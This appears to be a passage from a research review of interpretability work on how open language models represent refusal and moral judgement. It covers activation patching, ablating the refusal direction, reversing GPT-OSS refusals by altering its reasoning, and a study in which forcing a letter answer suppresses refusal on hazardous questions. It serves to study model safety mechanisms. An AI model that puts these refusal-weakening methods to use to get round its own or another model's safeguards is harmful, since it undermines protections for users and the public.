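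Other networks show the same mismatch between variance and function. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), confirmed that changing these representations changed the network's answers. Reversing its answer about the complex feature took much smaller changes than reversing its answer about the simple one.

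*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines the importance of a direction in a language model as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In a Mistral model, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the activations of a much later layer.

### The other three models

Reblitz-Richardson ran patching experiments on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 as well. For Llama, the patches were at layer 12, because by layer 16 the model appears to have already settled on whether to refuse. The transfer coefficients for the moral subspace and for harm alone were:

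| Model | Refusal | Judgement | Refusal, harm-only patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace transfers most of the full effect for both refusal and judgement, considerably more than harm alone does. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals use moral content broadly, while OLMo's use harm. This contrast concerns how much the moral subspace adds to harm, not how much harm contributes. Patching harm alone transfers more of the refusal effect in Llama than in OLMo (0.59 against 0.33), although the two measurements come from different layers.

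The result for OLMo also depends on the layer. The claim about harm depends on the gap between judgement and refusal within OLMo, which is 0.42 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 12. Llama's refusal transfer is still about twice OLMo's at layer 12, and this is the clearest difference between the two models.

Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the moral content in Llama might just be harm. One harm direction covered 3.6% of the moral subspace that raises the refusal signal when a patch adds harmful content. Four harm directions covered 21%, while four directions computed from differences in sentiment covered 24%. Harm therefore does not account for the result, but "moral" may also be too specific a description, since the subspace overlaps just as much with sentiment. This check used patches that add harmful content, whereas the 0.85 comes from patches that remove it.

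Qwen's result is inconclusive. Its refusal transfer is 0.54 (interval 0.42 to 0.69). The whole interval is above the harm-only value of 0.38, so its refusals probably use more than the harm direction. But the gap between refusal and judgement is 0.12, based on 19 pairs, and its interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, 0.6% of the samples fitted the pattern claimed for OLMo, 44% fitted the one claimed for Llama, and the rest fitted neither.

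In GPT-OSS's written reasoning, the refusal direction is closer to the harm direction than to other moral content, but this correlation does not show that harm causes the refusals. The refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace perpendicular to harm. Reblitz-Richardson has not run the patching test on GPT-OSS, because the test relies on altering refusal by changing a few directions, and no single direction had removed refusal from this model.

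## Moral judgement: a moral channel or a general one

Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B also made its moral judgements worse. The intact model correctly answered 36 of 48 forced-choice questions about moral scenarios (0.75), and the ablated model correctly answered 29 (0.604). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal and moral judgement are entangled in this model. The ablation may have removed moral information, or it may have damaged a route the model uses to evaluate anything, or to choose between any two answers.

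### Seven lost answers

Random ablations of matched size left Llama's accuracy at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007, or about a third of one answer. Removing the persona direction left it at 0.75. General disturbance therefore doesn't explain the loss, although the size of the loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 answers to 12.

The same kind of ablation raised OLMo-3's score from 36 to 38 and lowered Qwen2.5's from 42 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson reports that both changes are within the range of random ablations, but gives that range only for Llama. If Qwen's range were as narrow as Llama's, its loss of three answers would fall outside it, and Qwen would differ from Llama only in the size of the effect.

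With the ablation at half strength, Llama gave four fewer correct answers (interval about one to eight) but still refused 90% of harmful requests, the same rate as before the ablation. The decline in judgement therefore cannot be a consequence of the model refusing less.

This order does not show that the direction carries moral content. Suppose refusals and moral verdicts both depend on whether the same total exceeds 4. A plainly harmful request scores 7 and a difficult moral question scores 5. A half-strength ablation that subtracts 2 lowers these scores to 5 and 3, which changes the moral verdict but not the refusal.

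Accuracy can also fall without any loss of information. Suppose 24 of the scenarios describe acceptable acts and 24 describe wrong ones, and the intact model judges 18 of each correctly. An ablation might make the model more approving, so that it approves all 24 acceptable acts and 19 of the wrong ones. That also gives 29 correct answers, yet the model could still rank the scenarios from best to worst as before. Counting Llama's errors separately for acceptable and wrong acts would show whether this happened.

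### Moral content or a shared route

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the loss to Llama's refusals depending on the moral subspace. In the patching experiments, this subspace carried most of the effect on refusal in Llama but much less in OLMo. On this account, a refusal direction computed from Llama contains moral content, so removing the direction damages judgement.

Patching would give the same results if refusal and judgement both depended on a general signal of how good or bad something is, because patching any subspace that contained this signal would move both. The part of the moral subspace that drives Llama's refusals did overlap about as much with sentiment as with harm.

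Two other measurements give the moral explanation little support. After the ablation, newly trained probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations) still identified moral content in Llama with 100% accuracy, so the ablation left moral content in the model, though it may have removed a part that judgement needs. The refusal and judgement directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 at Llama's decision token, so there is no sign that removing one removes much of the other.

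A more direct check would measure how much of Llama's refusal direction lies in the moral subspace, at a position where the positive control passes. The explanation requires a substantial overlap in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson reports a projection fraction of 0.10 for the direction ablated in OLMo, but there is no corresponding figure for Llama.

### The same loss with a control task

The judgement test contained only moral questions. Suppose someone repeated the ablation with two further sets of 48 questions in the same format, one about manners and one about facts. The loss of seven moral answers would then have a different meaning depending on the other results:

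| Moral answers lost | Manners answers lost | Factual answers lost | What the ablation probably damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Moral judgement |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | Evaluation in general |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | Answering questions in this format |

The control questions would have to be about as difficult as the moral ones. An easy task has few answers close to the decision threshold, so ablating the channel might not change any answers even if the task used it.

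Forty-eight questions per task would also be too few. The interval for Llama's loss, 0.06 to 0.25, is 0.19 wide. If the control task were equally noisy, the interval for the difference between the two losses would be about √2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.27 wide. A loss of three or four answers on the control task would then be hard to distinguish from a loss of none or of seven.

### Moral, normative and descriptive phrases

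In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran controls of this kind on 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions, including the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

They wrote pairs of short phrases in which a change of one to three tokens makes one version better than the other:

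| Kind of pair | Shared words | Better version | Worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking | 80 |
| Normative | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding | 107 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought | 40 |

"Normative" here means judged by a standard other than morality, which could be manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, five annotators who did not know the intended categories gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

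The models completed each phrase after either "is morally" or just "is". Two example sentences preceded the phrase to encourage a good-or-bad completion. Liga and colleagues scored each completion as the probability of 14 positive words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's. The models received plain text without a chat template, so the results do not concern the decision token.

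### Heads that looked moral

Liga and colleagues looked for heads involved in moral judgement by copying each head's output from the better version of a phrase into the model's run on the worse version and measuring how much the score changed. An early comparison used descriptive control phrases, which also had different endings and answer words from the moral phrases. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral phrases than on these controls, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When the controls were normative phrases with the same ending and answer words, the average effects were almost equal (a ratio of 1.03), so most of the apparent specialisation came from the choice of control.

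They then divided each head's effect by the total over all heads:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

In each model, the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality were tested on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads' share of the effect was the same for moral pairs as for normative ones, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

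The heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but this difference may not reflect a role in judging people's conduct. Liga and colleagues also tested 58 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt left out "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the normative pairs. When the prompt included the word, their share was about halfway between the shares for normative pairs and for pairs about things.

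Ablation gave similar results. Replacing the ten heads' outputs with their means removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs when the word "morally" was included, and 18% and 21% when it was not. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the ablation removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random sets of ten heads. A researcher with only the ETHICS result and the random control could easily have concluded that these heads were specific to moral judgement.

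Features from sparse autoencoders failed a similar control. Liga and colleagues selected features that were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. These features responded almost as strongly to the phrase about the harvest when it ended in "is morally", and hardly at all to moral phrases without that word. Across 14 autoencoders, their activity on descriptive phrases with "morally" was 70% to 99% of their activity on moral phrases.

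### When the model has to choose

The results for the ten heads were weaker when the models answered with a letter instead of an evaluative word. Liga and colleagues showed both versions of a pair as options A and B and measured the model's preference between the letters. Removing the ten heads reduced this preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on normative ones. Removing random sets of heads reduced it by 5% and 7%, but the ten heads had a larger effect than every random set in only six models for moral pairs and seven for normative pairs.

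A control task used the same options but asked which one contained a particular word, which requires no evaluation. In the base versions of Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, the ablation removed the whole preference in both tasks, so the loss on the moral choice is not evidence that it damaged evaluation. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation removed 44% of the preference in the moral choice and 15% in the word task. Most of the loss on the moral choice probably reflects damage to evaluation, but without the word task, all 44% would have looked like such damage.

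These figures are relevant to Llama's seven lost answers because those also came from a forced-choice test. They suggest that damage to a general evaluative route could lower moral accuracy, and that some of the loss could come from trouble answering the question at all. But Liga and colleagues removed heads, while Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction, and nobody has shown that the direction acts through those heads.

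### Stance and category directions

Liga and colleagues used half of the moral and normative pairs to compute a stance direction, which separates better from worse. The direction is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the better and worse versions. They then added it to the activations for the other half of these pairs and for all the descriptive pairs.

Adding the direction once, three-quarters of the way through the network, raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40% to 240% of the usual gap. This held for moral, normative and descriptive pairs in all 14 models, with and without "morally" in the prompt. The cosine between stance directions computed separately from moral and normative pairs ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, far above 0.41, the 95th percentile for random pairs at OLMo's decision token.

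This is the strongest evidence that the models have a general channel for evaluation, because a single vector changes every kind of judgement. But the direction may largely represent the positive or negative word that the model is about to produce, since it is measured so late in the network. Adding it would then make the model judge any phrase more favourably, even if the model had reached its moral and other judgements in different ways. The result is therefore clearer evidence that the judgements share a route to the output than that the model works them out in the same way.

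The evidence from removal is also less uniform. Liga and colleagues found neurons whose activation shifted consistently between the better and worse versions of normative pairs, then removed them and tested the models on other pairs. When the prompt included "morally", removal lowered the gap for both moral and normative pairs in 10 of the 14 models. Without the word, the results varied. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, removal lowered both gaps by 3% with "morally" in the prompt, but raised the moral gap by 15% and the normative gap by 7% without it.

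The category direction is the difference in means between moral and normative phrases. It separates moral topics from other normative topics, regardless of whether the act is good or bad. Adding the direction made all 14 models more likely to call something a matter of morality when asked what kind of matter it was. But when the models judged good or bad without the word "morally", adding the direction lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. The models therefore have a direction for recognising moral topics, but adding it does not selectively change moral verdicts.

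### Small effects specific to morality

Some interventions did affect moral judgements more than other judgements. For eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues estimated the direction in the middle layers that would make moral words more likely than words for other standards, such as "safety" or "politeness". Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the moral gap by 2% to 11% in seven of the models. The normative gap fell by about half as much or not at all. They computed the direction from vocabulary words, so the result cannot come from selecting the direction on the test pairs. When the prompt included "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

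Liga and colleagues found a similar result for neurons in four Llama models. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between moral and normative pairs, then replaced that activity with its average on pairs not used in the selection. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the moral gap by 9% and raised the other two by 1%, again without "morally" in the prompt.

Moral phrases often involve particular subjects, such as children or theft, so the neurons might respond to those subjects. To check this, Liga and colleagues wrote twin phrases that differ in who bears the consequence. For example, the moral twin describes leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened, and the prudential twin describes leaving the driver's own unfastened. Removing the neurons weakened moral and prudential judgements to a similar degree. Only the two Llama-3.1-8B models showed a larger loss for the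 moral twin, by one or two percentage points.

The loss in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment seems large by comparison. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would give 24 correct answers, and the ablation removed 7 of the 12 correct answers above that level. A percentage change in the gap can't be compared directly with a change in accuracy, because a small shift in the gap can reverse many close decisions. Still, the general evaluative route is a more obvious explanation for the loss than the moral-specific parts found so far.

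### Decoded but unused

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, offers a clear parallel to the probe result in Llama, where moral content remained readable while judgement got worse. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of the same event.

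A probe distinguished the sympathetic version from the condemning one with 92.0% accuracy in the base model and 96.5% in the tuned model. The models differed much more in how the version affected their answers. The outcome was the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", which are the scores a model converts into probabilities. Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic version moved this difference by 12.18 in the tuned model (95% interval 9.48 to 14.82) and by 0.04 in the base model (−0.09 to 0.16).

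The framing direction (the difference in means between the sympathetic and condemning versions) also aligned more closely with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No" after tuning. At layer 25 of 34, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.31 in the tuned one.

Patching at layer 20 confirmed that the tuned model uses the framing information. Copying the last token's activation from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 88.5% of the difference in answers, while copying in the other direction reproduced 52.1%. The tuned model tended to condemn anyway, which may explain the asymmetry.

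Individual heads mattered too. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most towards the "Yes" direction reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers left it at 12.41 on average. Ablating another ten heads, which opposed the shift, raised it to 14.65. Ablating both the contributing and the opposing heads gave 7.51, exactly the original shift plus the two separate changes.

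The affected route is again broader than morality. In the tuned model, the framing direction also aligned with the difference between other evaluative words, such as "good" and "bad" or "correct" and "incorrect". The peak cosine averaged 0.16 over nine such pairs, compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". The framing may not be purely moral either, because sympathetic and condemning accounts also differ in emotional tone, and a control with matched emotional vocabulary contained only ten dilemmas.

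A model trained only to continue text may not treat "Yes" or "No" as an answer to the question, so the base model's unchanged answers do not show that base models never use evaluative information. When Liga and colleagues gave their models a phrase followed by "is", the models favoured positive words more for the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs, and half of those models were base models. Instruction tuning may therefore connect existing information to a particular kind of answer rather than create the ability to evaluate.

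OLMo-3 shows a related pattern over training. Reblitz-Richardson found that its moral subspace was nearly complete by the end of pretraining and the first stage of instruction tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees. The final refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the direction computed from the same contrast in the base model. That is low, but about twice the 95th percentile for random directions. This is consistent with the model learning moral distinctions before it learns a route to refusal.

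But tuning did little to connect OLMo's internal moral readings with its judgements. Their agreement rose from 37.5% to 50.0% over three stages of tuning, and their correlation rose from −0.19 to only 0.05. The large change in Gemma may therefore depend on the model or on the question.

### Directions for different moral concerns

Even if a model uses one route for all evaluative answers, it can represent different moral concerns separately before that point. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines this in three OLMo base models, using the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones and used the probe's weights as the direction for that concern.

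In OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. One way to picture this is to write each direction as a shared part and a separate part:

vᵢ = √0.26 s + √0.74 uᵢ

where s and all the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.26. About a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared, and about three-quarters is specific to its concern.

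The shared part may not be specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could reflect how emotionally charged the sentences are, which the non-moral concepts did not control for. It would also help to test directions for good and bad manners. If they contained the same shared part, "normative" or "evaluative" would describe it better than "moral".

The study measured geometry and did not change the models' answers, so it shows that moral concerns are separable but not that judgement uses them separately. Reblitz-Richardson's later preprint on refusal claims causal evidence that ablating individual foundation directions in OLMo-3 had specific effects, which became more specific in deeper layers, but it gives no figures. According to Liga and colleagues, Yu and colleagues traced moral foundations in 14 models, compared them with social norms, and tested for causal effects by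 steering, which pushes activations along a direction.

An ablation could test for separate moral routes more directly by removing the care direction and measuring judgements about care, fairness and manners. If only judgements about care got worse, the effect would be specific to care. If judgements about care and fairness got worse but those about manners did not, the effect would be moral but not specific to care. If all three got worse by similar amounts, the direction would more likely affect the general route.

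## Effects measured at a ceiling or after the decision has been made

At half strength, Reblitz-Richardson's ablation made Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgements less accurate but left its refusal rate at 90%. The refusal signal may still have weakened, because when a model refuses nearly everything, the signal can fall a long way before many decisions change (saturation). An intervention can also show no effect because the experimenter applied it at a layer where the reply was already determined.

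### The same shift from different starting points

Suppose the probability of refusal, p, depends on an internal score x through a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Adding or subtracting 1 then has very different effects depending on the starting score:

| Starting score | Refusal probability | After subtracting 1 | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% (−23.1 points) | 73.1% (+23.1) |
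| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% (−15.0) | 95.3% (+7.2) |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% (−2.9) | 99.3% (+1.1) |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.3% (−0.4) | 99.9% (+0.2) |

An experiment with 100 requests would easily detect the 23-point drop but almost certainly miss the 0.4-point one. Near the ceiling, subtracting has more than twice the effect of adding, even though the internal shift is the same size.

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), convert the probability back to the score. For a model choosing between two tokens, the log-odds equal the difference between the tokens' logits, so the logit difference changes by exactly 1 in every row of the table.

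### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that this choice of metric can change which parts of a model seem important. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads are known to push the model away from the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda changed the sentence so that the model no longer favoured that name, then patched in each head's original output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

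Both opposing heads passed this test when the metric was logit difference, but only one passed when it was probability. In the changed sentence, the name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off was −0.027, and the head that failed scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda changed the sentence more drastically, the name's probability fell to 0.0005. Both heads then failed the test with probability but still passed with logit difference.

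The metrics also gave different results for where GPT-2 XL processes facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching MLPs at the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times the effect of patching them at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda's general reason for using logits is that most patching effects are roughly additive in them, so probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. They suggest using several metrics, at least one of them continuous.

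Moral judgements can be saturated too. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), the probability that a model assigned to approval was below 0.1 for 59% of the test questions. Shi therefore measured the log ratio of the probabilities of approving and disapproving words. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences changed this measure by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the kind of question, but raised overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%. The steering clearly affected the judgements, but seldom by enough to change whether an answer was correct.

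Logit difference can also mislead, because it ignores every token except the two it compares. If the probability of a refusal's first word rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 while that of an answer's first word stays at 0.0001, the logit difference rises by about 2.3, even though the next token will almost certainly be neither word. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference in probabilities alongside the logit difference for this kind of reason.

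Saturation can also occur inside the model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), an attention head that gives a token a small weight α starts to draw heavily on that token only once the underlying score has risen by about ln(1/α), or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. An optimised direction can produce a change this large where patching the full activation does not. A full patch may therefore have no effect because attention is saturated, while an effect from an optimised direction may require a larger change than real prompts produce.

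### Llama's inconsistent refusal changes

Reblitz-Richardson found apparent saturation when repeating the OLMo-3 patching experiment on Llama, which refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests before patching. The patches replaced the content of a harmful request with that of its harmless counterpart. In OLMo, this shifted the activation at the decision token away from refusal by an average of 0.083. In Llama, the direction of the shift varied from pair to pair, with a median of 0.029 towards refusal and a standard deviation of 0.31.

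The same patches moved Llama's judgement readout consistently, with an interval that excluded zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the patches worked and that refusal was already at its limit.

The judgement result shows that the patched-in content influenced the decision token. This makes a coding error in the patch, such as copying activations to the wrong tokens, much less likely. But it doesn't validate the refusal readout, because a badly estimated refusal direction would leave the judgement readout unaffected. It also doesn't explain why the refusal changes were inconsistent. The results could look the same if Llama's refusals depended on different information from its judgements.

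Saturation also does not obviously explain why the changes varied so much. The readout is a position along the refusal direction, which, unlike a probability, has no built-in maximum. If it were saturated anyway, the patches should hardly have moved it. But the standard deviation of the changes was nearly four times OLMo's average effect, although the two models' scales may differ. The standard deviation also grew from 0.296 to 0.352 as the requests became more severe. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this growth to deepening saturation, but on a logistic curve, deeper saturation would make the changes smaller.

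Whatever the cause, it made Llama's transfer coefficients unusable at this layer, because their denominator is the effect of the full patch. When that effect is close to zero, small errors in estimating it change the coefficient greatly. If the restricted effect is 0.02, estimates of 0.01, 0.001 and −0.01 for the full effect give coefficients of 2, 20 and −2. Reblitz-Richardson's interval for the comparison between refusal and judgement ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Before paying for a larger run, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that no practical number of pairs would narrow the interval enough, and discarded an early sign that Llama's refusals depended on more than harm.

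### The asymmetry between adding and removing harm

Requests that the model refuses about half the time avoid the ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 36 pairs for which Llama's refusal rates were between 0.4 and 0.7, and patched them in both directions at layer 16. Adding harmful content moved the refusal readout by 0.142 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.212). Removing it moved the readout by −0.014 (−0.084 to 0.052), and the changes were about equally likely to be positive or negative. A ceiling cannot explain the second result, because refusal on these requests could have risen or fallen.

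To compare the two effects, Reblitz-Richardson uses an asymmetry statistic:

A = (|e| − |d|) / (|e| + |d|)

Here e is the effect of adding harmful content and d is the effect of removing it. A is 1 if only adding has an effect, −1 if only removing does, and 0 if the effects are equally large. For Llama at layer 16,

A = (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.128 / 0.156 ≈ 0.82

The statistic A discards the signs of the effects. It would be 0.46 whether removing harm changed refusal by −0.052 or by +0.052, even though the positive change would mean the model became more inclined to refuse. Llama's removal effect could plausibly have either sign, so its A is hard to interpret without the two separate effects.

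On OLMo, A was −0.20 at the same layer. Llama therefore seemed to have a latch that OLMo lacked, so that harmful content could push it towards refusal but removing that content could not bring it back. Most of this difference disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison at layer 12:

| Layer | Llama-3.1 (95% interval) | OLMo-3 (95% interval) | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
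| 16 | 0.82 (0.19 to 0.98) | −0.20 | 1.03 (0.16 to 1.61) |
| 12 | −0.28 (−0.47 to 0.03) | −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.32) | 0.26 |

At layer 12, removing harm had the larger estimated effect in both models. Llama's change between layers is fairly clear, because its two intervals do not overlap. The remaining gap of 0.26 between the models has no published interval. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough interval of −0.09 to 0.61, so the effect at this layer could be the same in both models or still differ considerably.

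### Does Llama decide earlier?

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's decision is already determined by layer 16. A patch affects only what the model computes after it. If attention heads have carried the relevant information from the request to the decision token by layer 14, replacing the request's activations at layer 16 does not remove that information from the decision token.

The main evidence comes from removing harmful content at different layers of Llama:

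| Layer patched | Effect on the refusal readout | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 16 | −0.014 | No |

In OLMo, removal still had a consistent effect at layer 16 (−0.62), which suggests that OLMo's decision occurs at that layer or later. The head that contributes most to OLMo's refusal direction is also in layer 16.

An early decision explains why removing harm at layer 16 did nothing in Llama, but not why adding harm there still had a clear effect. If the decision were final, neither patch should have an effect. Perhaps later layers can still raise Llama's refusal signal but not lower it, which would be the kind of latch that Reblitz-Richardson rejects. The drop in A at layer 12 shows that the asymmetry depends on the layer, but not that the asymmetry at layer 16 is an artefact.

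The layer at which Llama decides is also uncertain. The experiment tested only one layer after the supposed decision, and the largest removal effect came just before the effect vanished. In the full comparison at layer 12, the removal effect was −0.57, about five times the −0.11 in the table. Reblitz-Richardson reports both as consistent effects, but the difference shows that effect size depends on more than the layer. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several possible choices between layers 8 and 14. The choice matters because the transfer coefficients behind the claim that Llama's refusals use broad moral content come from layer 12.

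These readouts are internal, so they don't directly show when Llama's replies become fixed. A direct test would use patching to add and remove harmful content at each layer, on the same borderline requests, and count how many replies changed. If the replies are fixed by layer 16, neither adding nor removing harmful content should change them from that layer on.

### Reversing refusals in GPT-OSS

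Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether changes to GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning could reverse its decisions. At first, all 7 decisions to answer became refusals, but none of 7 refusals became answers. This gives

A = (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1

The model therefore seemed able to change its mind only towards refusal.

The bootstrap interval for A had a width of zero. This looks like perfect precision, but resampling seven identical results always gives the same result. Reblitz-Richardson instead uses the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit for zero events in n trials at about 3/n:

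3/7 ≈ 0.43

The rule is meant for larger samples. An exact calculation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35, so the data are still consistent with a reversal rate of about a third.

GPT-OSS also started out refusing almost all of the harmful requests, while its refusal rate on the harmless ones was not at a ceiling. In the logistic example, suppose the harmless requests start at a score of 0 and the harmful ones at 4. Adding 1 to the harmless scores raises refusal by 23.1 percentage points, and subtracting 1 from the harmful scores lowers it by 2.9. A is then (23.1 − 2.9)/(23.1 + 2.9) ≈ 0.78, even though the internal shifts are equally large.

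Borderline requests avoided this problem on Llama, but only 5.6% of the harmful requests had refusal rates in the middle range on GPT-OSS. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used the graded test described earlier. Its stronger interventions reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat on the same requests.

If the initial and graded tests had the same underlying reversal rate, results as uneven as 0 of 7 and 6 of 10 would occur only about 3% of the time. The small sample therefore probably does not fully explain the initial zero, and the stronger intervention may have made the difference. The 6 of 10 gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 83%. The repeat shows that the result is fairly stable for these requests but adds no evidence about others. The evidence is purely behavioural, because the movement along the refusal direction that accompanied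 the reversals was not specific to them.

GPT-OSS's activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly from the start of the reasoning, yet changes to that reasoning could still reverse the outcome. The point at which harmfulness can be read from the activations therefore cannot be used to determine when the decision was made.

### Multiple choice and free text

The answer format can also push an outcome to its limit. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with free-text versions of them. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused in multiple choice, even on questions it usually refused in free text. It also answered those questions correctly about as often as questions it never refused. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern but refused much less often than Llama in free text.

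Epifantsev and colleagues scored refusals differently in the two formats. In multiple choice, they counted a refusal only if the most likely first token was not one of the answer letters. In free text, they searched the whole reply for refusal phrases. But scoring does not explain the entire gap, because Llama's activations differed too. For questions that Llama mostly refused in free text, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in free text and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple choice, where it was close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The corresponding difference in Qwen was weak and based on few refused questions.

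Epifantsev and colleagues then ablated ten of Llama's heads that promote the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.645, while the probability of "I", the word that opens nearly all of Llama's refusals, rose from about 0.0075 to 0.05. The letter's probability changed about three times as much as that of "I", but its log-odds fell by only 0.6, while the log-odds of "I" rose by 1.9. The ablation therefore strengthened the refusal signal considerably, though refusal remained unlikely. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal did not re-emerge after the corresponding ablation.

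The first word of a reply is a convenient measure of refusal, but its reliability depends on how often the model refuses. In free text, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", as did 1.7% of its other replies. Because the other replies were about nine times as common, roughly 13% of the replies that began with "I" were not refusals. For Qwen, which rarely refused, about 40% of the replies that began with the words chosen to identify refusals were not refusals, even though only 0.8% of its other replies began with those words.

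The disagreement between formats complicates the comparison of refusal and judgement in Llama, because Reblitz-Richardson scored moral judgement by forced choice and refusal from generated replies. This difference may partly explain why the half-strength ablation affected judgement but not refusal. A multiple-choice test of refusal would not settle the question if refusal were already near zero in that format, because no ablation could lower it much further. Asking the moral questions in free text would be more informative, using scenarios that are about as hard for the intact model to decide as the borderline requests.
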